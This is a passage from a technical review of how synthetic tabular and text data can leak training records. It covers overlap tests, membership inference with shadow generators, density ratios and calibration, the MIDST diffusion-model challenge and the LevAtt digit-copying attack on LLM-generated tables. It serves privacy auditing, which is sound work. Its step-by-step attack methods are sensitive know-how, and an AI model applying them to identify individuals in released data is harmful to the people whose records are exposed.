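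The BLEU score between synthetic and real records was 4.62 out of 100. Van Velzen and colleagues called this encouraging and took it as evidence that the system was not merely memorizing or reproducing expressions from the source records. They also reported a BERTScore of about 0.65, which they interpreted as a sign that the synthetic records kept much of the clinical content without copying sentences.

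A BLEU of 4.62 rules out wholesale copying but not a short copied passage. The synthetic records averaged 9,412 characters, or roughly 1,400 words. If one of them contained a 60-word passage copied from a patient and shared no other word with the real records, it would score about 4, or less if the penalty for short texts applied. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the score could not have detected it, and would be even less likely to reveal a reworded account of one patient's accident. With only 13 patients, comparing each synthetic record with each real one by hand would have been feasible.

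A classifier trained to tell real records from synthetic ones separated them perfectly, largely because the synthetic ones were shorter. The synthetic records therefore looked different from the originals by this measure too, but the difference in length has no bearing on whether they reveal any patient's details.

Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful audit in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*. They started with 63,142 case notes on 1,682 clients of a US agency that helps people with housing. A model running on their own computers extracted facts from the notes. They used these facts to estimate how needs, services and setbacks usually occur together and follow one another, then drew invented case histories from the estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the synthetic notes from the invented facts, with a changing selection from 146 real notes, stripped of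 identifiers, as style examples. The release contains 3,137 notes on 87 invented clients.

The overlap check compared each synthetic note with the real notes used as its examples, 18,822 pairs in all. It would have flagged any pair that shared a run of ten tokens or had a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.10. No pair reached either limit, and the longest shared run was eight tokens. Using both limits was sensible because the Jaccard test can miss a passage pasted into a 1,000-word letter, which the run test would catch.

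They also searched the entire real collection for the synthetic notes' 210,039 distinct 10-grams and found 13, which they list in full and describe as standard phrases of the field. Most read that way, for example "called and left a message requesting a return call". But 12 of the 13 occur in only one real note each, and one of those 12 includes the words "bus pass to get back to his camp". A rule that treats strings found in a single document as suspicious would flag these 12 for investigation.

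The matching 10-grams probably arose by chance, like the phantom disclosures in the financial documents of Amin and colleagues. Copying is unlikely because the writing model saw only the example notes in full, and no synthetic note shares more than eight consecutive tokens with its examples. A comparison set written without any real notes had no matches among 10,419 10-grams. However, the main set's rate would produce only about 0.6 matches in a sample of that size, so the comparison cannot settle whether the matches arose by chance.

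Any leak would more likely come through the invented histories. If one client had a very unusual sequence of events, the estimates could pass it on, and GPT-5.2 would describe it in words that no real note contains, so the 10-gram search could not find it. Lin and colleagues therefore added a membership test, which checked whether the example notes were closer to the synthetic notes than other real notes were. They reported the AUC, which is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen example note above another real note. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.48 when they compared extracted facts and 0.53 when they compared embeddings of the text.

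Those results are reassuring about the 146 example notes. They show little about the remaining clients, because the "other real notes" used for comparison included some that had helped fit the estimates. Lin and colleagues describe the overlap and membership results as screens for leakage and disclaim any formal privacy guarantee. They also call the audit evidence against "paraphrase-level copying", but the 10-gram counts do not support that claim.

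Ive, Viani and colleagues (2020) looked directly at unusual wording in *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing*. They trained a model on hospital discharge summaries of 24,273 patients of a London mental health trust. The model rebuilt each sentence from a few key phrases in the real sentence and details such as the patient's diagnosis, age and gender. Names had already been removed, but the researchers worried that rare details could still identify someone, such as a mention that newspapers had reported an accident.

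They sorted the n-grams in the training data by frequency. For each length they chose 1,000 sentences with an n-gram from the rarest quarter and 1,000 with one from the most common quarter, and had the model regenerate them. They then counted how often the chosen n-gram was already in the key phrases and how often it was in the output:

| Length of n-gram | Rare: in the key phrases | Rare: in the output | Common: in the key phrases | Common: in the output |
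|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 40% | 48% | 16% | 48% |
| 3 words | 12% | 34% | 4% | 43% |
| 5 words | 0.8% | 29% | 0.3% | 41% |

Ive and colleagues subtracted the input from the output for two-word sequences and concluded that the model had memorized only 8% of the rare ones. They argued that most rare information came in through the key phrases, where a filter could remove it, and judged the risk of revealing identifiable information to be low.

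The longer sequences look less favourable. The same subtraction gives 22% for rare three-word sequences and 28% for rare five-word ones, so the model produced more than a quarter of the rare five-word sequences although the key phrases almost never contained them in full. Some of this is ordinary language skill, because the key phrases often supplied part of the sequence, and a rare sequence can consist of common words. Running the same count on patients whose summaries the model had never seen would separate skill from memorization. Ive and colleagues had set aside 1,349 such patients for testing, but ran the count on training sentences.

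## Membership inference as a test of one record's influence

Ive and colleagues counted rare phrases without comparing patients in the training data with patients outside it. Membership inference makes that comparison for a single person by testing whether an attacker can tell from a release if that person's record was used in training.

### The game

Researchers describe the attack as a game between an attacker and a tester who holds real records. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, fix a target record x and play it as follows for tables:

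1. The tester draws n − 1 other records at random from the population.
2. A coin toss decides who takes the last place. On heads it goes to x, and on tails to another random record.
3. The tester trains a generator on the n records and draws a synthetic dataset from it.
4. The attacker receives the synthetic dataset and x, and guesses heads or tails.

The tester repeats the game many times. An attacker who ignores the release wins about half the rounds. The attacker never sees the training data but knows the full record x from the start, and usually also knows the type of generator and has other records from the same population.

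The coin flip chooses between the two cases that the definition of memorization compares, training with x and training without it. A win rate reliably above one half means that x changes what the generator produces, even if no synthetic row looks like x.

In this version the other records change every round, so the result averages over many datasets the hospital might have held. Yao and colleagues keep the actual training table and, in half the rounds, replace x with a held-out record. That test comes closer to what a hospital with one table wants to know. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines a game in which the coin decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training data or a fresh one. A tester can then train a single model and try the attack on many records, but the result combines records whose risks may differ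 widely.

### Average success and confident success

Most attacks score each record and label it a member if its score is above a threshold chosen by the tester. The true-positive rate is the share of members above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members above it. The AUC is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

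Suppose a tester tries an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attack recognizes ten members by some unique trace in the release and gives them the highest scores. It scores everyone else at random. A random member has a 1% chance of being one of the ten, and otherwise outranks a non-member half the time:

AUC = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

With the threshold just below the ten highest scores, the attack correctly identifies ten patients with no false positives, even though it looks like a failure judged only by its figure of 0.505. A different attack could also reach 0.505 by scoring all members very slightly higher, without identifying anyone.

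Carlini and colleagues found this kind of gap in attacks on an image classifier. The simplest attack, which labels an image a member when the model's error on it is low, was right about 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it was most confident about. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. A stronger attack found 8.4% of them at that rate, though its overall accuracy was only about four points higher. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

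Low false-positive rates matter because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might check. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents are in the training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 500 members and 4,950 other people, so about nine in ten of the people it flags are not members. With rates of 10% and 0.1%, it flags 100 members and 99 others.

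Very low false-positive rates are hard to measure. Yao and colleagues test attacks on diffusion models with 200 non-members per release. Even if an attack flags none of the 200 as members, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, that when testers pool scores from many people and apply one threshold, the false-positive rate differs between people, so a reported 0.1% may not hold for a particular individual.

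### Shadow generators

An outsider cannot retrain the hospital's generator with and without x, but can train imitations of it, known as shadow generators. Meeus and colleagues carry out the attack in six steps:

1. Collect reference records from the same population, leaving out x. For a US census extract they used 10,000.
2. Build 4,000 training sets of 1,000 records each. Put x in half of them and a random record in its place in the other half.
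3. Train a generator of the hospital's type on each set, and draw 1,000 synthetic rows from each generator.
4. Turn each synthetic dataset into a list of counts. Each count uses a random selection of columns and records how many synthetic rows match x in all of them. For numerical columns, a row matches if its value is no larger than x's.
5. Train a classifier on the 4,000 lists, each labelled "with x" or "without x". They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
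6. Compute the same counts on the real release and let the classifier decide.

The birthplace of the hospital's only patient from Iceland appears in about 63% of IndHist's 1,000-row releases if she was in the training data, and in none otherwise. An attacker who infers that she was in the training data whenever a release contains that birthplace gets a true-positive rate of 63% with no false positives, and an AUC of 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.82. The attacker doesn't have to guess in advance that birthplace is the revealing column, because the classifier learns it from the shadow releases. For most people no single count is decisive, so the classifier has to combine small shifts in many counts.

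Risk also varies greatly between people. Against a Bayesian network trained on UK census records, the attack had an average AUC of 0.54 for ten randomly chosen respondents and 0.86 for the ten who lay furthest from their five nearest neighbours in the real data. Testers can therefore use distances between real records to help find people at risk, even though distances from synthetic to training rows are little help in judging whether those people are exposed.

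The main drawback is computing time. Attacking one record took Meeus and colleagues between 1.5 and 6 hours, so testing all 1,000 people in a small dataset could take up to 250 days. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* (Fantino, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) left shadow generators out of its comparison for this reason, and methods such as *ReMIA* (2026) are designed to replace them with something that needs less computation.

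### Density ratios

Another family of attacks needs no shadow generators. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, call theirs DOMIAS. It looks for places where the generator produces more rows than the population would justify:

score(x) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

Here p_G(x) is the density of synthetic rows around x, and p_R(x) is the density of real people around x, which the attacker estimates from reference records.

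Older attacks used only the numerator, or something close to it. Fantino and colleagues describe one that measures the distance from x to the nearest synthetic row and another, called a Monte Carlo attack, that counts the synthetic rows within a set distance of x. Both tend to flag ordinary people as members of the training data. Suppose 40 of 1,000 synthetic rows lie near a typical patient and 5 lie near an unusual one. By count alone, the typical patient seems more likely to be in the training data. If 40 of 1,000 reference records also lie near the typical patient but only 1 lies near the unusual one, the ratios are 1 and 5, and the unusual patient seems more likely.

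The ratio also does not depend on the scale used to measure the data. Changing the scale multiplies both densities at x by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. An attack that uses only the numerator can give different results for the same data, because a peak in the density of incomes can disappear when the attacker switches from euros to the logarithm of euros.

When van Breugel and colleagues tested the parts of their attack separately, using the ratio instead of the numerator alone brought the largest gain, more than a better method of estimating densities did. On synthetic versions of about 40,000 heart-failure records, the attack was much more successful on a minority of patients who took a particular type of blood-pressure drug than on the rest. Most older attacks made that minority look safer than average.

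Density ratios are difficult to estimate with many columns and few records, and small errors in a tiny denominator produce large errors in the score. The reference records also show what the population looks like rather than what the generator would have produced without x. Some generators overproduce certain kinds of people regardless of who is in the training data, and those people will get high ratios even if they were never members.

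### Calibrating a similarity score

Reference releases address the last problem. The attacker trains several generators on reference data, adds x to the training data of exactly half of them, and measures how similar x is to each of their outputs. The average is the similarity to expect when nothing is known about membership. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, write that an uncalibrated score "conflates membership signal with the target's intrinsic difficulty", and correct it by computing:

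calibrated score = S(x, release) − ½ × (average S with x + average S without x)

S can be any similarity measure from the earlier sections, such as n-gram overlap or closeness of embeddings. The two averages are over reference releases from generators trained with x and without it, respectively. Sun and colleagues subtract the baseline when the measure is on a logarithmic scale and otherwise divide by it, but the idea is the same.

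Take two clinic letters, one made of stock phrases and one about the coach crash, with invented similarities:

| | Stock letter | Coach-crash letter |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the hospital's release | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average similarity to reference releases trained with the letter | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average similarity to reference releases trained without it | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.20 |
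| Calibrated score | 0.00 | +0.10 |

Raw similarity would flag the stock letter, even though that letter would look the same in the release whether or not the generator had seen it. The calibrated score instead flags the crash letter. If the crash letter had not been in the training data, its similarity would have been about 0.10 and its calibrated score −0.10. Subtracting the baseline turns a similarity measure into a guess about membership. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of calibration to turn ordinary text similarity into an attack. The attacker averages the similarity between x and its closest synthetic texts, then divides by the average of that figure over the reference models.

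The attacker has to judge the gap against how much similarity varies from one release to the next. Carlini and colleagues fit one bell curve to the scores of models trained with x and another to the scores of models trained without it, then divide the height of the first curve at the observed score by the height of the second. In the crash letter example, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both curves, a similarity of 0.30 is about 3,000 times as likely if the letter was in the training data as if it was not. With a standard deviation of 0.20, it is only 1.6 times as likely, so the attacker learns very little.

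The holdout set in a distance test also provides a baseline, but only for the population as a whole. Calibration estimates how close this letter would be to the output if the generator had never seen it. Ganev and De Cristofaro make the same criticism of distance tests, calling them "non-contrastive".

The benefit of calibration varies. In the comparisons by Carlini and colleagues, the uncalibrated attack on a small language model was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. An earlier method that uses the midpoint between "with" and "without" as each record's threshold was right 65.7% of the time. On images, the midpoint threshold lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 56.3% but raised the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from zero to 1.7%. Sun and colleagues, working only from synthetic text, found almost no benefit. Calibrating against real reference texts raised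 the best AUC by 0.009 on average, and calibrating against reference releases made no detectable difference. Their test was unfavourable to calibration, though. Most of the 60 settings held little signal because the generator had either been trained with differential privacy or never been fine-tuned on the private texts. They also used only four reference sets per record and compared the best of 32 similarity measures in each case.

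### Attackers without reference data

Shadow generators, density ratios and calibration all normally need records from the same population as the training data. *Finding Connections* (2026) doubts that an outsider would have such records, or know how the generator worked, when a hospital or bank releases data. This matters legally because, under the EU's data protection regulation, whether data count as anonymous depends on the means of identification that someone is "reasonably likely" to use.

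Van Breugel and colleagues reply that a hospital cannot control what data an attacker obtains elsewhere, so a careful publisher should assume the attacker has good reference data. They also found that reference data from a moderately different population still helped, and that even a rough bell curve based on published summary statistics was better than having no reference data.

*Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) tests an attacker who has only the released synthetic data. The attacker trains a second generator on that data and builds shadow training sets from its output instead of from reference records. Averaged over two census datasets and two types of generator, the attack was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% when the attacker could query the original generator and about 77% with real reference data. If x was in the training data, the release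 already carries information about it, and so do the shadow sets that are supposed to exclude it. Guépin and colleagues think this lowers the success rate.

These results weaken the objection but don't remove it. The targets were ten records chosen because they were especially vulnerable, and the attacker still knew which type of generator the publisher had used. The objection applies only to outsiders, since a hospital auditing its own release has plenty of real records to use as references, including the holdout set it needs for a distance test.

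### When membership is harmless

What membership in a dataset reveals depends on how its records were chosen. Britain's statistics office published a 1% sample of census records for England and Wales, and learning that a neighbour is in it reveals only that the office happened to select that person. Membership in a disease registry, however, can reveal a diagnosis. Van Breugel and colleagues give the example of an insurer that has a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset and wants to know whether an applicant's record went into it, because that would mean the applicant probably has cancer.

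A successful membership inference attack shows that the generator depends on one person's record, even where membership itself is harmless. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues note that protection against membership inference implies protection against worse attacks, such as those that recover a hidden attribute or a whole record. If releases look nearly the same whether or not the generator was trained on record x, then anything an attacker can learn when x is included can be learned nearly as well when x is left out.

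That argument does not cover inferences from population patterns, such as those that Golob and colleagues drew from Synthpop's output about people who were never in the training data. A successful membership attack also does not show that an outsider could recover the record, since the attacker in the game already has all of x. A high AUC for a census respondent is therefore a warning about the generator, and the harm depends on what else the release exposes.

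### What a failed attack leaves open

The protection in that argument is protection against every possible attacker, and a test tries only a few. Ganev and De Cristofaro ran three established attacks on a single outlier in a reduced version of the US census extract, with CTGAN as the generator:

| Attack | What it examines | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Groundhog | Summaries of each column, such as its mean, variance and rarest values | 0.65 |
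| Querybased | Counts of rows that match the target in random selections of columns | 0.80 |
| DOMIAS | Ratio of synthetic to reference density | 0.56 |

The person and the type of generator were the same each time. A developer who had run only DOMIAS could have reported that the outlier was nearly impossible to detect. With 200 test generators, an AUC near 0.5 has a sampling error of about 0.04, so DOMIAS's 0.56 is hard to tell from guessing, but the difference between 0.56 and 0.80 is far too large to be chance. The best attack so far sets a lower bound on the risk, which a better attack might raise.

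The ranking also changes with the generator. For PATE-GAN, another neural generator, Groundhog scored 0.57 and the other two scored 0.55. Ward and Wang (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, compared many attacks across generators and datasets, found that none was always best, and recommend combining several.

Failed attacks are also weak evidence of privacy. In a 2020 competition on synthetic data, no entrant's attack beat random guessing on at least half of the datasets. Van Breugel and colleagues argue that such results gave a false impression of privacy because the attacks made poor use of reference data. They warn publishers against treating the failure of their own attack as a guarantee of privacy. A limit on how well any attacker can do has to come from how the generator was trained, as with differential privacy.

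The lower bound depends on a sound estimate, and choosing the best of many attacks after seeing the results inflates that estimate. Sun and colleagues checked this with a combined attack that selected its measures on separate data. Against a generator trained without differential privacy, its AUC was 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for the best measure chosen after seeing the results. Jälkö and colleagues show that drawing all the shadow training sets from one fixed pool of records also makes people look more vulnerable than they are.

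Massoli and Spagnuolo checked a failed attack more carefully than most. They first ran it on a release that copied the training data, where it reached a perfect AUC of 1, so a failure elsewhere could not be due to a broken program. They also ran it with the membership labels shuffled, to check that it then did no better than chance. On their real release, the AUC averaged 0.498 over twenty splits of the test records, with a standard deviation of 0.029. But copying is the easiest leak to detect, and the test portion of each split had only 299 members. An attack that identified three of them with certainty and guessed about the rest would have raised the AUC by 0.005, far too little to notice.

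## Tabular generators that pass distance tests and reveal members

Ganev and De Cristofaro built artificial unsafe releases to pass the distance tests. Yao and colleagues, including Ganev, ran the same tests on the output of commonly used generators and also attacked it with membership inference.

### Three generators on three datasets

They tested IndHist, Baynet (a Bayesian network) and CTGAN on three tables: Adult, an extract of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census; Bank, 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign; and the 1% sample of the 2011 census for England and Wales. For each of the nine pairs of generator and table, they picked 100 training records that lay far from their neighbours. They used shadow generators to prepare an attack on each record, then tried it on 1,000 other generators, half of them trained with that record.

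In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed the DCR, NNDR and IMS tests. The two exceptions were both Baynet. On the UK census, 12% of its datasets failed at least one test, though only 1.1% failed DCR. On Bank, 0.4% failed at least one test and none failed DCR. In most combinations, the attack still reached an AUC of 0.6 or more for a significant fraction of the targets, and 0.8 or more for some. Yao and colleagues take an AUC of 0.6 or more as a sign of leakage.

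Yao and colleagues compared the attack's AUC on all the UK census datasets with its AUC on the 88% that passed, and found no meaningful difference. This is weak evidence that failing a test means nothing, because leaving out 12% of the datasets can hardly change the result. If the attack had worked perfectly on the failing datasets and had an AUC of 0.80 on the others, the overall AUC would still be only about 0.85. Comparing the failing datasets directly with the passing ones would have been more informative.

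The DCR test usually compares distances at the 5th percentile, so it ignores a handful of near-copies like the four in the hospital example. Yao and colleagues tried every percentile from 0 to 10 on Adult and Baynet, and every dataset still passed. At percentile 0 the test compares only the smallest distances, so the closest synthetic row was no nearer to the training data than the closest holdout row was. The leak in these releases therefore did not come from near-copies that the 5th percentile had missed.

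The 100 targets were unusual people, so the results could overstate the risk to everyone else. For Adult and Baynet, Yao and colleagues therefore attacked all 1,000 people in the training table. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, and every synthetic dataset again passed all the tests. With 1,000 test generators per person, an attack that guessed at random would almost always have an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56, so chance does not explain the 200.

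### The respondent from the Netherlands

The attack did best against the census respondent whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands", with an AUC of 0.94. Since 92% of the CTGAN models trained with this person's record produced the value and none of the others did, an attacker could skip the shadow generators and use a single rule: guess that the person was in the training data if the value appears anywhere in the release. Those 92% of releases outrank every release from a generator trained without the record, and the remaining 8% tie with them:

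AUC = 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96

The trained attack did slightly worse than this one-line rule, probably because its random selections of columns usually combine native country with other columns, where the revealing synthetic row may not match. The measured 0.94 is therefore a lower bound on this person's risk, and the rule gives a higher one.

DCR misses this leak and can even make the release look safer because of it. Adult has 15 columns, nine of them categorical, and this example counts mismatches only in those nine. Suppose CTGAN writes "Holland-Netherlands" into an otherwise ordinary row. The row differs from some American respondent in country and two other columns, and from the Dutch respondent in five columns, so its nearest training row is the American and its DCR is 3. Had CTGAN written "United-States" instead, the DCR would have been 2. The value that reveals the Dutch respondent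 therefore moves the row further from the training data. In a release of 1,000 rows, this raises the mean DCR by 0.001 and leaves the 5th percentile unchanged unless the row was among the closest 50 or so.

A developer could add a check for values that only one person has. Yao and colleagues accept this but point out that it would cover only one kind of leak, since combinations of individually common values can also reveal members. Fifteen columns can be combined in 32,767 ways, and nobody knows beforehand which combination matters for which person, but an attack that learns from shadow generators doesn't require that knowledge.

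### Diffusion models and the MIDST challenge

Diffusion models are newer than these three generators and usually produce more realistic tables. In 2025 Canada's Vector Institute held a public competition, MIDST, to test how well outsiders could attack such models. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results. The organisers trained diffusion models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Competitors received 30 practice models and were told which records were members, then had to score records for 20 final models without this information. Half of the records were members. The tracks differed in whether competitors got the model as well as the synthetic data, and in whether the data was a single table or included linked tables about the bank's clients and accounts.

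The organisers scored each entry by the share of members it identified while wrongly accusing 10% of non-members, so guessing would score 10%. Over three months, 71 participants made more than 700 submissions. The winning scores were:

| What the attacker has | Single table | Linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |
| Synthetic data and the model | 46% | 35% |

A team from Carnegie Mellon University won all four tracks, and *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains how. A diffusion model learns to predict random noise added to its training rows, and its predictions tend to be a little better for rows it was trained on. An attacker can add noise to a target row, have the model predict that noise, and treat a small error as a sign of membership. The result depends heavily on the noise. Against the single-table model TabDDPM, a fixed noise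 pattern gave an AUC of at most 0.67. The best of 1,000 patterns gave 0.73, but an attacker can't know which pattern that is.

The team computed the error for 300 noise patterns at seven noise levels, so they didn't have to choose among patterns. This gave 2,100 numbers per row, and they used the practice models to train a small neural network to tell members from non-members based on these numbers. The AUC rose to 0.79 for TabDDPM and 0.72 for ClavaDDPM, which handles linked tables. When they had only synthetic data, they first trained their own diffusion model on it and used that model to measure the errors. SecMI, an established attack on image generators, did hardly better than guessing on TabDDPM.

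At a false-positive rate of 10%, even the best MIDST attack would flag 460 members and 9,900 other people in the earlier example of the city. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the winning attack more strictly. They trained ten TabDDPM and ten ClavaDDPM models, drew one synthetic dataset from each, and scored 200 members and 200 non-members per model. They counted only the members who scored higher than every non-member. By chance, about one member in 200 would do so.

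All 20 datasets passed the distance-to-closest-record (DCR) test. With synthetic data only, the attack identified more than 5% of members on most of the datasets and more than 10% on some. With access to the model, it identified more than 20% on all ten TabDDPM datasets and on more than half of the ClavaDDPM datasets. In those cases, the attacker could identify more than 40 of the 200 members without mistaking any non-member for a member, though 200 non-members are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate.

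In a University of Alberta course project, *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, Cheng and Bahmani (2025) attacked two diffusion models, TabDDPM and TabSyn. They used two datasets on which TabSyn's developers had reported good distance-to-closest-record (DCR) results for both models. With access to TabDDPM, they reached an AUC of 0.97 on 12,330 online shopping sessions and 0.83 on 30,000 credit card clients. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they found 75% of members in the shopping data but only 6% in the credit card data. Their attacker was well informed, having trained on a fifth of the records with their membership labels.

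Their attack did not work on TabSyn, which also had the better DCR results, so the distance measure and the attack ranked the two models the same way. But the attack assumes that a model makes smaller errors on members, and TabSyn made larger ones, so the failure may only mean that the attack did not suit TabSyn. MIDST is also inconclusive about TabSyn, because most competitors concentrated on TabDDPM.

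In the Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production*, the organisers and several companies later examined how much the winning attack depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with the model did about as well when practising on transactions from different bank accounts (44%, against 43% with matching data), and only somewhat worse when half the columns in the practice data were scrambled (42% against 46%). One practice model was nearly as good as 50. The attack was more sensitive to wrong guesses about how the model was trained. When the attacker had only synthetic data and trained the practice models far too briefly, success fell from 25% to 11%, about the level of guessing.

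### Whether distance tracks risk at all

A measure that fails as a pass/fail test can still help a developer compare releases. Yao and colleagues argue that DCR doesn't do this either, because they found no correlation between mean DCR and attack success. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that unsafe releases pass DCR tests.

A plot for Adult and Baynet compares each target's AUC with the mean DCR of the datasets used to attack that target. The AUCs ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 whatever the mean distance. But all of these datasets came from the same type of generator, trained on the same table with at most one record exchanged, so their mean distances were likely to be similar. The plot shows that a developer cannot use one figure for a whole release to identify which people are at risk. It does not test whether a generator with a low mean DCR exposes more people than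 one with a high mean DCR.

For the diffusion models, the correlations between mean DCR and the share of members identified without false positives were:

| Model | Attacker has synthetic data only | Attacker also has the model |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| ClavaDDPM | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Each correlation is based on only ten models, so the 95% confidence interval for 0.47 runs from about −0.23 to 0.85, and the intervals for the other three are wider. A true correlation of 0.47 would mean that greater distance goes with more leakage, the opposite of what developers assume. The data also can't exclude a useful correlation in the expected direction.

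Comparing different generators is a better test, and *ReMIA*, from the Italian synthetic data vendor Aindo, has the numbers for one. Its version of DCR asks, for each training record, whether the nearest synthetic row is closer than the nearest holdout row. If the answer is yes for significantly more than 50% of training records, the release fails. The comparison sets this share beside the AUC of a shadow-generator attack on the most unusual record:

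| Generator | Adult: share closer to synthetic | Adult: attack AUC | California: share closer to synthetic | California: attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baynet | 76.4% | 0.83 | 74.0% | 0.81 |
| Synthpop | 56.6% | 0.79 | 41.4% | 0.86 |
| Aindo's generator | 47.8% | 0.63 | 18.9% | 0.88 |
| PrivBayes, loose privacy setting | 34.0% | 0.80 | 8.5% | 0.84 |
| ARF (random forests) | 19.7% | 0.63 | 26.0% | 0.53 |
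| CTGAN | 12.5% | 0.59 | 9.3% | 0.87 |
| PrivBayes, tighter privacy setting | 0.7% | 0.51 | 8.1% | 0.83 |

PrivBayes is a version of Baynet with differential privacy, and California is a table of housing data. On Adult, the two measures rank the generators in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation is 0.75 on the UK census and −0.21 on California. Seven generators is a small sample, but the Adult result suggests that distance carries some information about risk. The California results show why it is unreliable. CTGAN passes there with a share of 9.3%, far below the limit, but the attack on its most unusual record has an AUC of 0.87. The share is taken over all the training records, so it is a poor measure of the risk to one extreme record.

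This version of DCR also did badly as a pass/fail test. It flagged 3 of the 33 combinations of dataset and generator, while the shadow-generator attack found leakage in 19 of the 21 it covered. One of the three was Baynet on Adult, for which every synthetic dataset passed in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Both groups trained Baynet on 1,000 records, but they used different distances. Yao and colleagues also used only the closest few percent of synthetic rows, whereas the Aindo comparison used every training record. Some of the failures Yao and colleagues found may therefore come from the usual pass rule rather than from measuring distance itself.

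The very low shares in the table come from poor synthetic data. For seven out of eight people in Adult, the nearest CTGAN row was further away than the nearest real stranger. CTGAN's rows were so unrealistic that a classifier told them from real ones with an AUC of 0.99. A generator can pass a distance test comfortably by writing poor data, but the case of the Dutch respondent shows that poor data can still leak. Realism may also explain much of the agreement on Adult, since generators that follow the training data more faithfully tend to write closer rows and reveal more.

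The Vector Institute tested the relation in another way, by changing one setting of a diffusion model at a time. Its DCR figure is the share of synthetic rows nearest to a training record, minus the share expected by chance. Attack success is again the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 10%, for an attacker who has the model:

| Setting changed | Attack success | Excess DCR share |
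|---|---|---|
| Training steps, from 5,000 to 500,000 | 10% to 52% | 0.006 to 0.106 |
| Training records, from 100,000 down to 5,000 | 14% to 61% | 0.020 to 0.290 |
| Noise-removal steps, from 10 to 4,000 | 19% to 43% | 0.044 to 0.042 |
| Model size, from smallest to largest | 19% to 48% | 0.044 to 0.054 |

DCR rose with the risk when the developers trained for longer or on fewer records, both common causes of overfitting. It did not follow the risk when they changed the other two settings. With 50 noise-removal steps, the excess share was 0.104 and the attack found 26% of members, but with 500 steps the share fell to 0.047 and the attack found 46%. DCR also did not respond to the number of synthetic rows released. For models trained on 10,000 records, the attack found 48% of members when the attacker had ten times as many synthetic rows as training records, compared with 34% when the two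 numbers were equal.

These results support the claim that distance sometimes rises and falls with risk, but that a developer cannot know in advance whether it will do so for a given generator, dataset or setting. This is a narrower claim than saying that distance and risk are uncorrelated.

### Digits copied by language models

Language models can also generate tables by writing each row as text. A developer either fine-tunes a small model on the private table or shows a large model some real rows in its prompt and asks for more like them. In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that such models sometimes copy strings of digits, and that ordinary distance measures don't detect the copying.

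Suppose a patient's hospital bill was 18,327.45. Numerically, a synthetic bill of 98,327.45 is 80,000 away from it, and one of 18,401.90 is only about 74 away. But a model that had memorized the patient's row and got one digit wrong would produce the first. The Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, is 1 for the first bill and 5 for the second.

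The attack, LevAtt, converts every row to a string and finds the synthetic row with the smallest Levenshtein distance to the target. If that distance is small, it classifies the target as a member. It needs only the synthetic data. Ward and colleagues first tried it on models given 32, 64 or 128 real rows in their prompts, and those rows were the members. They did 315 runs per model across 35 datasets.

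| Model | Average AUC, all 315 runs | Average AUC, best 20 runs | Members found with no false positives, best 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

An attack that only guessed would average about 0.6 on its best 20 of 315 small tests, so the 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini means little. The 0.97 for the other two is far above that. In one run with TabPFN-v2, a model built for tables, LevAtt separated all 128 members from the non-members, while attacks based on ordinary distances and densities failed.

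RealTabFormer, a generator fine-tuned from the language model GPT-2, is the most telling case because its training includes a safeguard based on Euclidean DCR. The safeguard kept synthetic rows away from real ones by that measure, but LevAtt, which uses a different measure, still reached AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70 on five datasets. On most of them, LevAtt did better against RealTabFormer than against any other fine-tuned model. Against GReaT, which starts from the same language model but lacks the safeguard, its AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.58. LevAtt did no better than guessing against CTGAN and a similar neural generator, TVAE, neither of which writes numbers digit by digit.

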